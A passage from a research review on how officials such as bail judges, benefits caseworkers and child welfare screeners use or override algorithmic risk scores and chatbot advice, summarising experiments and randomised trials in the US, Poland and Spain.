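In the pretrial experiment, participants who saw the risk score responded more sharply to differences in risk. The score reduced the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%, and raised it by 8.7 points at a perceived risk of 60%. Overall, the change in weighting reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, which widened the racial gap by 1.9 points. Participants didn't seem to notice that they were giving risk more weight, since those who saw the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who didn't.

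Green and Chen say their data rule out some other explanations, such as greater confidence in one's own estimates. But the percentages may not mean the same thing to people who saw the score and people who didn't. Few people know what a 25% risk of default looks like. If the score mainly changed the number people attached to the same impression of an applicant, their predictions would fall but their decisions would hardly change, which is roughly what happened with the loans. In the pretrial experiment, people who saw the same score may also have agreed more about each defendant's risk. Their decisions would then follow the average prediction more closely even if nobody had changed how much risk they would accept.

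Better predictions of default did not produce more loans, so the usual argument for risk scores fails under either possibility. But both possibilities make it less certain that the score changed people's values. Lay people earning a few dollars online are also a poor substitute for judges, who know the law and have seen hundreds of defendants. Green and Chen reply that judges and financial professionals share many of the same biases, which is a reason to repeat the experiment with those professionals.

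### Wrong answers from chatbots

All of these experiments used scores or short recommendations, but many officials now get help from generative AI tools. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey across several countries, found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini dominate public sector use, mostly because individual workers have adopted them. It also found that frontline workers use these tools at least as much as their colleagues but know less about the rules for using them.

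*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot gives caseworkers wrong advice. The study recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for food stamps. Their work is similar to that of frontline officials, but they aren't officials themselves and don't decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules, such as whether a particular client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 had no help, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers chose the suggestions in advance so that the chatbot's overall accuracy ranged from 53% for some caseworkers to 100% for others.

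Caseworkers answered 49% of questions correctly without help and averaged 70% with chatbot suggestions. Their accuracy was 76% with the best chatbots and 57% with the worst, which were themselves right 53% to 73% of the time.

Wrong suggestions still did a lot of damage. The researchers looked separately at 35 questions for which some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the accuracy above which a chatbot does more good than harm on each kind of question. This threshold is the loss from a wrong suggestion divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a right one.

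| Questions | Correct without help | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Accuracy the chatbot needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

On hard questions, almost any chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy, because they know few of the answers themselves. On easy questions, a chatbot has to be right about 80% of the time to avoid making them less accurate. The real chatbot that inspired the study answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. On a sample of 89 questions that it also had to answer in its own words, its accuracy fell from 85% to 76%.

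The figures for easy questions are tentative because there were only four such questions. The researchers also sorted questions by the control group's accuracy, so some "easy" questions may be ones on which that group was lucky. This would exaggerate the harm on easy questions and the benefit on hard ones. But the fall in caseworkers' accuracy on easy questions, from 75% unaided to 30% after a bad suggestion, is too large to dismiss.

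The caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. Even with a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy (correlation 0.04). They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and this rate did not change significantly with the chatbot's quality.

This fits one prediction from the theories of effort, that final decisions improve less than the tool does. Caseworkers whose chatbots were 80% to 93% accurate got 73% of answers right, and those whose chatbots were at least 96% accurate got only 3 percentage points more. But the cause seems different. In those theories, officials check less because they know the tool has improved. The caseworkers didn't know, and they spent about as long on each question (a median of 37 seconds) as people without a chatbot (38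 seconds). They may have tried to judge the suggestions and failed.

These results change what the Dutch experiments seemed to show. The Dutch participants saw the contrary evidence in the same table as the score, and about nine in ten followed the evidence. The Los Angeles caseworkers had to recall the contrary evidence from memory. Perhaps people can resist advice when the evidence against it is in front of them, but struggle when they have to notice the problem themselves. The two tasks differed in many other ways, so this explanation needs a direct test. If it is right, officials who read the full file should find it easier to resist mistaken advice than those who read only a summary.

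The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with AI, and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to account for their decisions. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), a field experiment on finding information in documents and analysing data, also found that the effect of generative AI on performance depended on the task.

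### Comparing the effects

The experiments measured different things, but most of the main results can be expressed on one scale. The last column below shows the number by which the odds of the outcome were multiplied, so 1 means no change.

| What the researchers changed | Outcome | Before and after | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from an algorithm instead of consultants, Dutch citizens | Followed the score | 10.5% to 11.1% | 1.07 |
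| The same, Dutch civil servants | Followed the score | 8.6% to 4.8% | 0.54 |
| Moroccan surname instead of Dutch, citizens | Followed the score | 8.6% to 12.3% | 1.50 |
| The same, civil servants | Followed the score | 8.3% to 5.0% | 0.57 |
| Risk score shown, loan applicant with 30% perceived risk | Rejected the loan | 8.7% to 18.8% | 2.4 |
| Wrong chatbot suggestion instead of none, caseworkers | Answered correctly | 38% to 18.5% | 0.37 |
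| Right chatbot suggestion instead of none, caseworkers | Answered correctly | 38% to 73% | 4.4 |

The content of the advice mattered more than its supposed source. Telling people that an algorithm had produced a score changed the share who followed it by less than 4 percentage points, while a chatbot's suggestion moved the share of correct answers by about 20 points in one direction and 35 in the other. The comparison is loose, because the caseworkers often didn't know the answer and so had more reason to take a suggestion. But it indicates that, for public agencies, whether staff can tell good advice from bad is more important than whether people favour machines over human experts.

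### What vignettes leave out

None of these experiments varied participants' workload. Participants in the loan and pretrial experiments took 19 minutes on average for the whole task, and nobody had a queue of claimants waiting. This is a serious omission if real authority follows information, as Aghion and Tirole's model implies, because officials should then accept more advice as their caseloads grow. An experimenter could easily test this by giving half the participants twice as many files in the same time. Until someone does, the high override rates in the Dutch experiments are a poor guide to how often busy officials override advice.

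Vignettes usually leave out supervisors as well. An official may accept advice because a manager tracks overrides, or because a mistake is easier to defend if the computer also made it. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat, in *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, designed a new version of the teacher experiment that randomly makes some participants accountable for their decision, to test whether accountability reduces selective adherence. Choi, Jo and Schnell (2026), in *Value alignment in the public sector*, registered a survey experiment that varies the management style of the participant's organisation and the values attached to the AI system. They planned to recruit 1,800 participants, and their registry entry lists no results.

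Repeated use could increase or decrease reliance. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials may defer more as they get used to systems that perform well, which is how automation bias seems to have developed in aviation and health care. In the 45-question Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers who had agreed with the chatbot more often on earlier questions were slightly more likely to agree with it again, whatever its quality. But people can also stop using a tool. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports on the same trial and on a 14-week pilot of the chatbot in real work, during which usage tended to decline. An experiment that puts a suggestion next to every question can't measure whether people would stop using the tool.

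Finally, the decisions in these experiments had no real consequences, such as a teacher losing her job or a defendant going to jail. Real consequences might make officials more careful, or more anxious to have a computer's recommendation on file in case something goes wrong. Researchers can run randomised trials on live cases. Grimon and Mills (2025) did so in *Better Together?* with child protection workers, who used an algorithm's advice without following it mechanically.

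## Decision records from courts, job centres and police forces

Decision records show how officials decide when they face real caseloads, supervisors and consequences, which vignettes leave out. But the records rarely show what an official would have decided without the advice, so researchers need a comparison to estimate the advice's effect.

The simplest method compares decisions before and after an agency adopts a system. In 2014, Mecklenburg County in North Carolina began using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit a new crime before trial. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that the county released more defendants, with no increase in missed court appointments or new charges. But the county changed other policies at about the same time, so the score may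 have contributed little to these results.

Researchers can make a sharper comparison when a tool uses a score cut-off. If it recommends release at a score of 5 and detention at 6, defendants just below and just above the cut-off should be much alike. A sudden drop in releases at the cut-off then suggests that the recommendation affected judges' decisions, at least for defendants near it. The most reliable method is to randomly choose the cases in which officials see the score.

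### The missing-outcome problem

It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved. A court finds out whether a released defendant came back for trial, but nobody observes what a detained defendant would have done if released. Researchers can't safely assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score, because the judge may have detained the more dangerous people after reading something alarming in the police report that the score ignores.

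In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined what share of bail judges in one US city made worse decisions than the algorithm advising them. The answer could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on how many detained defendants would have misbehaved if released.

Angelova and colleagues narrowed the range by using the court's rota, which assigns judges to cases more or less by chance, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. In an invented example, one judge releases 80% of the defendants with low scores, and 14% of those released get into trouble. Another releases 90%, and 16% get into trouble. If the trend continues, 18% would get into trouble under a judge who released everyone with a low score. That is an estimate for all low-scoring defendants, including those whom judges detained. Such an estimate depends on how the trend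 continues beyond the most lenient judge, but they got similar results with several ways of extending it.

### Kentucky: a recommendation with no new information

In June 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points over the following months. By the start of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

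Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the same reform to separate the effect of a prediction from that of a recommendation. Kentucky judges could already see each defendant's risk level before June 2011. The reform added a recommendation not to require money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk. If advice influences judges only by informing them, this addition should not have changed their decisions.

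Lenient decisions, meaning those that did not require money bail, became about 50% more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants, compared with the trend for high-risk defendants, who got no such recommendation. Some of this increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels and now had to consider them. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, the recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, even though judges could easily see without a computer that these defendants were low risk.

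Aghion and Tirole's model, in which real authority goes to whoever is better informed, doesn't explain this result well. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the judge's liability, because a judge who followed it can share the blame with whoever designed it if a released defendant commits a crime. The evidence is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because the recommendation also showed judges what the legislature wanted, and some may have followed its wishes. Albright's data end in 2013, so they don't show whether this effect faded along with the rest of the reform.

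In a 2024 version of the paper, Albright found that the recommendation benefited Black defendants less than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who handled more Black defendants responded to it less. The recommendation therefore widened a racial gap, even though the algorithm treated the two groups alike.

### Virginia: influence without better results

Virginia introduced a risk assessment for sentencing in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response, but with no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. In a 2019 version of the paper, they reported that people with higher scores got longer sentences, people with lower scores got shorter ones, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

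Judges departed from the advice in consistent ways. *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), reports that departures towards leniency were associated with an offender's age, marital status and employment. Black offenders got longer sentences than the advice implied. Some of these departures may reflect aims that the tool does not account for. For example, youth usually raises a risk score, but a judge may think it makes an offender less blameworthy, and sentencing law generally allows judges to consider blame as well as risk. The longer sentences for Black offenders have no such justification and may well reflect bias.

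Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the advice. Fewer people would have gone to prison, and reoffending would have been slightly higher. But the simulation assumes that imprisoned offenders, if released, would have reoffended at the same rate as released offenders with the same score, and the missing-outcome problem makes that assumption unsafe.

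### The quality of judges' overrides

In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, overrides are easier to assess because the law lets bail judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. The study covers October 2016 to March 2020. The algorithm recommended detention for anyone with the top score of 6 for new crime. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points between scores of 5 and 6, so the recommendation clearly influenced judges. Judges still overrode 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detention recommendations, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

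A lenient judge will see more released defendants get into trouble than a strict one, even if both are equally good at spotting risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had instead released the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than under the algorithm's, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The 10% who beat the algorithm were similar to their colleagues in experience and politics and overrode it about as often, but far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

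The better judges seem to have made good use of facts that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic cases. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, with no detectable change in misconduct.

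The judges in this city usually decided from a printed report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and prosecutors almost never attended. An override after a full hearing with lawyers on both sides might be better informed. The study compares judges who saw the algorithm's advice with the algorithm alone, so it doesn't show how well the same judges would have done without advice.

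### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, made that comparison. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial, which was the first to test how a risk score affects judges' decisions in real criminal cases. A clerk numbered new cases in sequence, and staff gave the judge a printout only if the number was even. The printout showed the PSA scores, the criminal history and age used to calculate them, and a recommendation. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard about the defendant's job, family and ties to the area.

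The judge (formally a court commissioner) chose mainly between a signature bond, which requires only a promise to return, and cash bail, which requires a deposit. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The interim data cover 1,891 people arrested in the first year. The table below is based on counts from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

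| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Judges matched the recommendation 70% of the time without seeing it. Seeing it raised the figure by 5.6 points, with a plausible range of about 2 to 10 points. Most of the agreement in cases where judges saw the recommendation would therefore have happened anyway, but records of those cases alone couldn't show this. The overall use of cash bail hardly changed, because the recommendation made judges stricter with some defendants and more lenient with others.

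Random assignment also gets around the missing-outcome problem when the aim is to compare judges with and without the score. A judge can make two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to someone who then gets into trouble, or requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly. But chance decided who went into each group, so the share of people who would behave well on a signature bond should be about the same in both. If judges in one group correctly give signature bonds to more of these people, they must be requiring cash bail from fewer of them. This gives

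change in error rate = change in wrong signature bonds − change in right signature bonds,

and court records contain both terms on the right.

In Imai and colleagues' preliminary counts, without the score, 22.4% of all defendants got a signature bond and then committed a new crime, and 52.4% got one and did not. With the score, the figures were 21.3% and 53.1%. Signature bonds followed by a new crime fell by about 1 point and those not followed by one rose by a little less, so the error rate fell by just under 2 points. The margin of error on this simple calculation is about 7 points either way, so the difference could easily be chance.

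Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for defendants' characteristics and found no statistically significant improvement for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The score also didn't make judges better at choosing which recommendations to override. If the score moved decisions only towards its own recommendations, it changed fewer than 6% of them, so it can't have raised or lowered accuracy by more than 6 percentage points.

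Using the tool's recommendations alone would have been worse, mainly because they required cash bail from more people who didn't need it. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, the same facts that the PSA uses and asked it to decide. It was also harsher and less accurate than the judge. But it wasn't given the police officer's account, and much stronger models have since appeared, so this result is weak evidence about current ones.

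An algorithm beat 90% of judges in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, but a score did worse than judges in Dane County. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and tested only how well judges and the algorithm ranked defendants by risk, while the Dane County study tested the recommendation as it stood, including the county's choice of how much risk justified cash bail. The tools also differed in quality. The city's scores predicted misconduct well, but in Dane County people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates.

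Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) reported the final results to the county in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner could see the score and 58% when the commissioner could not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. Yet 28% of defendants in the PSA group committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group. The score also had no significant effect on violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

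Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. The PSA didn't separate risky defendants from safe ones very well, and bail itself made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, even a perfect score could have prevented little misconduct, and the flat crime figures don't show that commissioners used the advice badly.

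In the trial, the same judge handled cases with and without the score, and could have learned from the printouts how to weigh criminal history in other cases. That would make the score look less influential than it was. The researchers tried to limit this problem by analysing only each person's first arrest in the study. Prosecutors and defence lawyers could also see the score whenever the judge could, so some of its influence may have come through their arguments.

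In January 2020, the county began printing the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody, according to a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. It did so without waiting for the results, and the final report came four years later.

### How modest are the effects in court?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had "at most, very modest" effects on courts and that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance. The first claim fits Dane County and Virginia, but the 30% to 40% rise in lenient bail decisions in Kentucky seems more than modest. The pooled evidence is also less clear than they imply. They cite a 2019 review of 22 studies, which found that risk assessment reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

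The claim about over-reliance is based largely on how often judges override the advice, but override rates don't show how much of the wrong advice judges accept. Angelova and colleagues found that the main problem in the city they studied was judges rejecting good advice, but they did not count how often judges accepted bad recommendations against their own better judgement.

### Polish job centres

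Officials seem to have deferred to two European systems much more than any of the American courts did to theirs. In 2014, Poland began sorting unemployed people into three profiles. A computer worked out the profile from registration data and an interview, and the profile determined which kinds of help a job centre could offer. Clerks could change the profile, but Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, reported in 2015 that they did so in fewer than 1% of cases. The reported reasons for leaving it unchanged included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

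That figure is hard to interpret without a comparison group, since clerks would have agreed with the computer some of the time anyway. Clerks also entered the interview answers, so a clerk who wanted a different profile could have entered a different answer, and the system would have logged the profile as accepted. Lipsky's account of frontline work would predict this kind of workaround. Even so, such a low override rate suggests that the clerks' power to change a profile meant little in practice.

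Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because the government had used a regulation to set the rules on personal data, which required a statute. Poland abolished the profiles in 2019, so the figure describes a system that no longer exists.

### Domestic violence cases in Spain

Spanish police use VioGén, which the interior ministry launched in 2007, to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers questions about the case, the system calculates a risk level, and the level determines how much protection the police provide. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the system's risk level in about 95% of cases.

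Officers could raise the risk level but not lower it, so the 95% includes cases in which an officer thought the level was too high but couldn't change it. A level that is too low is more dangerous for the woman, and officers could correct that mistake. Judging how often they missed it would require knowing the true danger in each case, but the missing-outcome problem arises here too, in a different form. If police protect a woman whom the system rates as high risk and nothing happens to her, no one can tell from the record whether the rating was wrong or the protection worked.

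VioGén 2 replaced the old version in January 2025. It dropped the lowest level, for cases with no appreciable risk, so every woman in the system is now classed as being at some risk. The 95% figure predates this change and may not describe how officers use the new version.

### Why influence fades in some places and not in others

Lack of time can't be enough by itself to make officials defer. Workload was among the reasons reported for deference in Poland, but bail judges with less than five minutes per hearing still overrode about 18% of recommendations. It may matter more whether the official already has an answer. A judge who reads a charge sheet has a view about release from years of deciding without a score. The Polish profiles were new, and a clerk who rejected one had to work out an alternative with no established practice to draw on. The caseworkers in Los Angeles were in a similar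 position when the chatbot gave them a wrong suggestion about a rule they didn't remember.

The officials also differed in how easily they could override the system. Judges in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied could override for any reason and didn't have to persuade a manager. Polish clerks had to worry about their supervisors, and Spanish officers couldn't override downwards. These differences match the override rates, but the three groups differ in so many other ways that the pattern is only suggestive.

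Blame can push officials either towards the advice or away from it. The public may hear about it if a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, but nobody finds out if a judge detains someone who would have been harmless. This missing-outcome problem protects judges who are too strict. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards, with little change in misconduct by defendants. The judges may have wanted the algorithm as cover, or they may have become stricter, since detaining someone is also the tough choice. Kentucky offers better evidence that judges value cover, because judges there followed a recommendation that made them more lenient and so put them at more risk of public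 criticism. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large US courts and likewise describes them as using scores strategically to manage competing pressures.

Local norms probably explain much of the fading. Kentucky's reform changed what judges had to consider, but they worked in the same courthouses with the same colleagues and prosecutors, and many gradually returned to their old habits. Virginia's judges also seem to have used the scores less over time. A judge may have little reason to keep consulting a score if nobody asks about it and decisions seem to turn out much the same without it. In Poland and Spain, by contrast, the system's output led directly to the next administrative step, a set of services or a level of protection, so officials could depart from it only by actively changing the result.

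None of these studies varied the effort an override takes while keeping everything else the same. A court could do so fairly easily by requiring a written reason for overrides in a random half of cases. If judges then accepted more advice of every kind, the requirement would only have made disagreeing more work, but if they mainly gave up their worst overrides, it would have made them think more carefully about when to disagree.

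## Child welfare risk scores: records, a randomised trial and recorded discussions

Court records rarely show what a judge thought of a risk score. Research on child protection in the United States offers some evidence of how officials view similar scores. Several counties use them, and researchers have studied them through decision records, randomised trials and recordings of staff discussing real families.

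American child protection agencies receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year, many from teachers, doctors and police officers. They can't visit every family, so staff choose which reports to "screen in" for investigation and which to "screen out", often within minutes. A mistake can leave a child in danger or put a family through an unnecessary investigation that is intrusive and sometimes traumatic. Grimon and Mills calculated that in California between 2014 and 2019, most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had already appeared in a report that the agency did not investigate.

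### What the score predicts

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced its screening tool in August 2016. The first version drew on records about the people named in a report, such as past contact with child protection, criminal history and use of public benefits. For each child, it predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if staff screened the report out, and whether the child would enter foster care within two years if staff screened it in. The tool turned each prediction into a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest score for any child in the report.

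The county later dropped the first prediction. According to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a review by the county's human services department, a high score for a repeat report could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Removal from home is a better sign of serious harm, but officials decide whether to remove a child, so the score predicts their decisions and only indirectly what will happen to the child at home.

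In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, even a child with the top score of 20 had only a 48% predicted chance of removal within two years. The predicted chance was 14% at a score of 15 and less than 0.5% at a score of 1. The Colorado tools also don't use information from the new report itself. A child with no history may therefore get a low score even if the caller alleges sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. Staff who depart from such a score aren't necessarily rejecting its prediction, so over-reliance and under-reliance are harder to measure here than with a tool that recommends a decision.

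### When Allegheny County's tool showed the wrong score

Allegheny staff must investigate some reports, such as those alleging bodily injury. They have discretion over most of the others, which cover matters such as neglect, truancy and parents' drug use. These other reports made up 79% of the total in 2017, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019). If a child scores 18 or more for the risk of removal, the tool marks the report as a "mandatory screen-in", but staff can still screen it out if a supervisor approves.

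After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so staff had seen incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to study whether staff followed incorrect scores. They recalculated the score each report should have had and compared it with the score staff saw. Most errors were small.

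Staff did well when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others they visited.

This doesn't show that staff noticed the errors, because a worker who never looked at the score and judged each report from the call and the family's records would have produced the same pattern. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in a later paper also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, could partly predict the errors from the details of the case. Families whose scores were too low seem to have been at higher risk than other families with the same correct score, and staff may simply have responded to that risk.

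The results were less reassuring when the tool wrongly displayed a mandatory flag. In the 2020 paper, staff screened in 57% of these reports, compared with 66% of all flagged reports, which suggests that they recognised some of the errors. The 2022 analysis gave a clearer measure of the flag's influence by comparing wrongly flagged reports with similar unflagged ones. It found that the odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high with the wrong flag. Investigators also seemed less likely to offer these families services afterwards, so some of the extra investigations may have been unnecessary. Only 41 reports had a wrong flag, and neither result met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance, but both are consistent with the idea that people accept more bad advice when rejecting it requires a supervisor's approval.

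Before the tool was introduced, staff screened in 65% of the reports that would have qualified for a flag and 61% of other reports. Afterwards, they screened in 77% and 49% respectively. Among reports that should have had a flag, staff investigated about the same high share whether or not the flag appeared. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that most of the reports with missing flags still showed fairly high scores, or that the tool had led staff to pay more attention to family history in general. If the second explanation is right, the tool influenced decisions even when its output was wrong.

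Staff probably avoided mistakes partly because they could still look up the correct records and because many had learned to screen reports before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than did the decisions of colleagues who had screened reports before the tool arrived. An agency with high turnover could therefore gradually lose some of this protection. But closer agreement with a score isn't a fault when the score is right, and newer workers may differ from experienced ones in other ways.

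### Racial gaps with and without staff judgement

Staff also narrowed the racial gap that the score alone would have produced. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, examined Allegheny decisions from August 2016 to mid-2018. If the county had followed the tool mechanically, the investigation rate for Black children would have been 20 percentage points higher than that for white children, but the actual gap was 9 points. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, found that the main results held with corrected data the county later supplied.

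Fogliato and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with somewhat different methods, and included decisions from before the tool:

| Share of reports screened in | Before the tool | Staff with the tool | Highest scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Black child in the report | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| Other reports | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 9 | 9 | 15 |

The last column describes a policy that the county never adopted. Compared with what staff did before, the gap in this table didn't change.

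A smaller gap is also weak evidence of good judgement. Black children in Allegheny tended to have higher scores, so any method that follows the scores only loosely will produce a smaller gap than the scores alone. Choosing reports by lottery would produce no gap, but it would protect children badly. Fogliato and colleagues found that at the same score, staff were more likely to investigate reports involving Black children, both before and after the tool was introduced. The gap was smaller with staff involved because they also relied on other information, and they did not override the score more readily for one group.

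Cheng and colleagues watched staff at work and interviewed them to find out what that other information was. Staff said they considered everything they knew about a family and adjusted for the tool's limitations. The tool was better than staff at predicting the outcomes it was trained to predict, but staff were aiming at different outcomes, so worse predictions wouldn't necessarily mean worse decisions. Researchers can learn from interviews why staff disagreed with a score, but not how often those reasons were good.

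Researchers still disagree about whether introducing the tool reduced racial gaps. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, conclude that it narrowed the gaps between Black and white children in both screening and removal from home. Their analysis of errors suggests that children in both groups benefited. Vaithianathan leads the research programme that produced these tools, so it would be useful for other researchers to repeat the analysis, but her role doesn't justify dismissing it.

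### Two trials in Colorado

A randomised trial avoids much of this uncertainty. Douglas County, Colorado, ran one with Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, who published their results in 2025. Small teams of caseworkers met to review new reports, and the county randomly chose which teams could see the score.

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) describe the score's effect on decisions as modest. Teams with the score were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk reports, but no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. Grimon and Mills report that discussions also became a little shorter.

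The Douglas trial couldn't show whether the score made children better off. A family's first report might go to a team without the score and its next report to a team with it, which made it harder to compare later outcomes. The pandemic also disrupted the trial.

Grimon and Mills ran a separate trial in another Colorado county. To avoid the first problem, they randomly assigned whole households, and each household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports between November 2020 and March 2022. A team of about five people heard the allegation read aloud and then looked up the score. For households in the control group, the screen showed no score. The team then discussed the case until everyone agreed on what to do. The meeting notes included the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

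Teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, and the score didn't lead them to investigate more children with high scores. But hospital records showed that children in the score group had 21% fewer visits for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children compared with 17 in the other group. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%.

A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also improved, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six outcomes in advance, but not the way to combine them. The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by 60%, from about 1.5% to 0.6%. They had not planned to test this, so the result needs confirmation. They found no clear change in repeat reports or removals from home, but the trial was too small to detect even fairly large effects on removals.

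Other evidence also suggests that teams made better choices with the score, which matters because the fewer hospital visits could be due to luck. The two groups of children should have been alike at the start, and teams investigated about the same share of each. Among the children whom teams screened out, those in the score group later suffered slightly less harm, which suggests that teams with the score were better at spotting children who didn't need a visit. Among the children they screened in, investigators found injuries in about 11% of the score group and 6% of the control group. The investigators didn't normally see the score, so they had little reason to look harder for injuries in one group.

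Grimon and Mills also examined the notes teams wrote while they talked. With the score available, mentions of siblings or custody arrangements and words about timing, such as "new" or "prior", each appeared 4 percentage points more often. The benefits to children came almost entirely from complicated reports, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the effort of piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. They can't rule out that seeing any number at all would have reminded teams to think about family history.

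Without the score, Colorado teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores. With it, that gap almost disappeared. Using the score seems to have reduced a racial gap in staff decisions in Colorado, whereas in Allegheny staff reduced the gap in the scores. Both findings could be true, but the Colorado results on race include only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had fewer than 50 children, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

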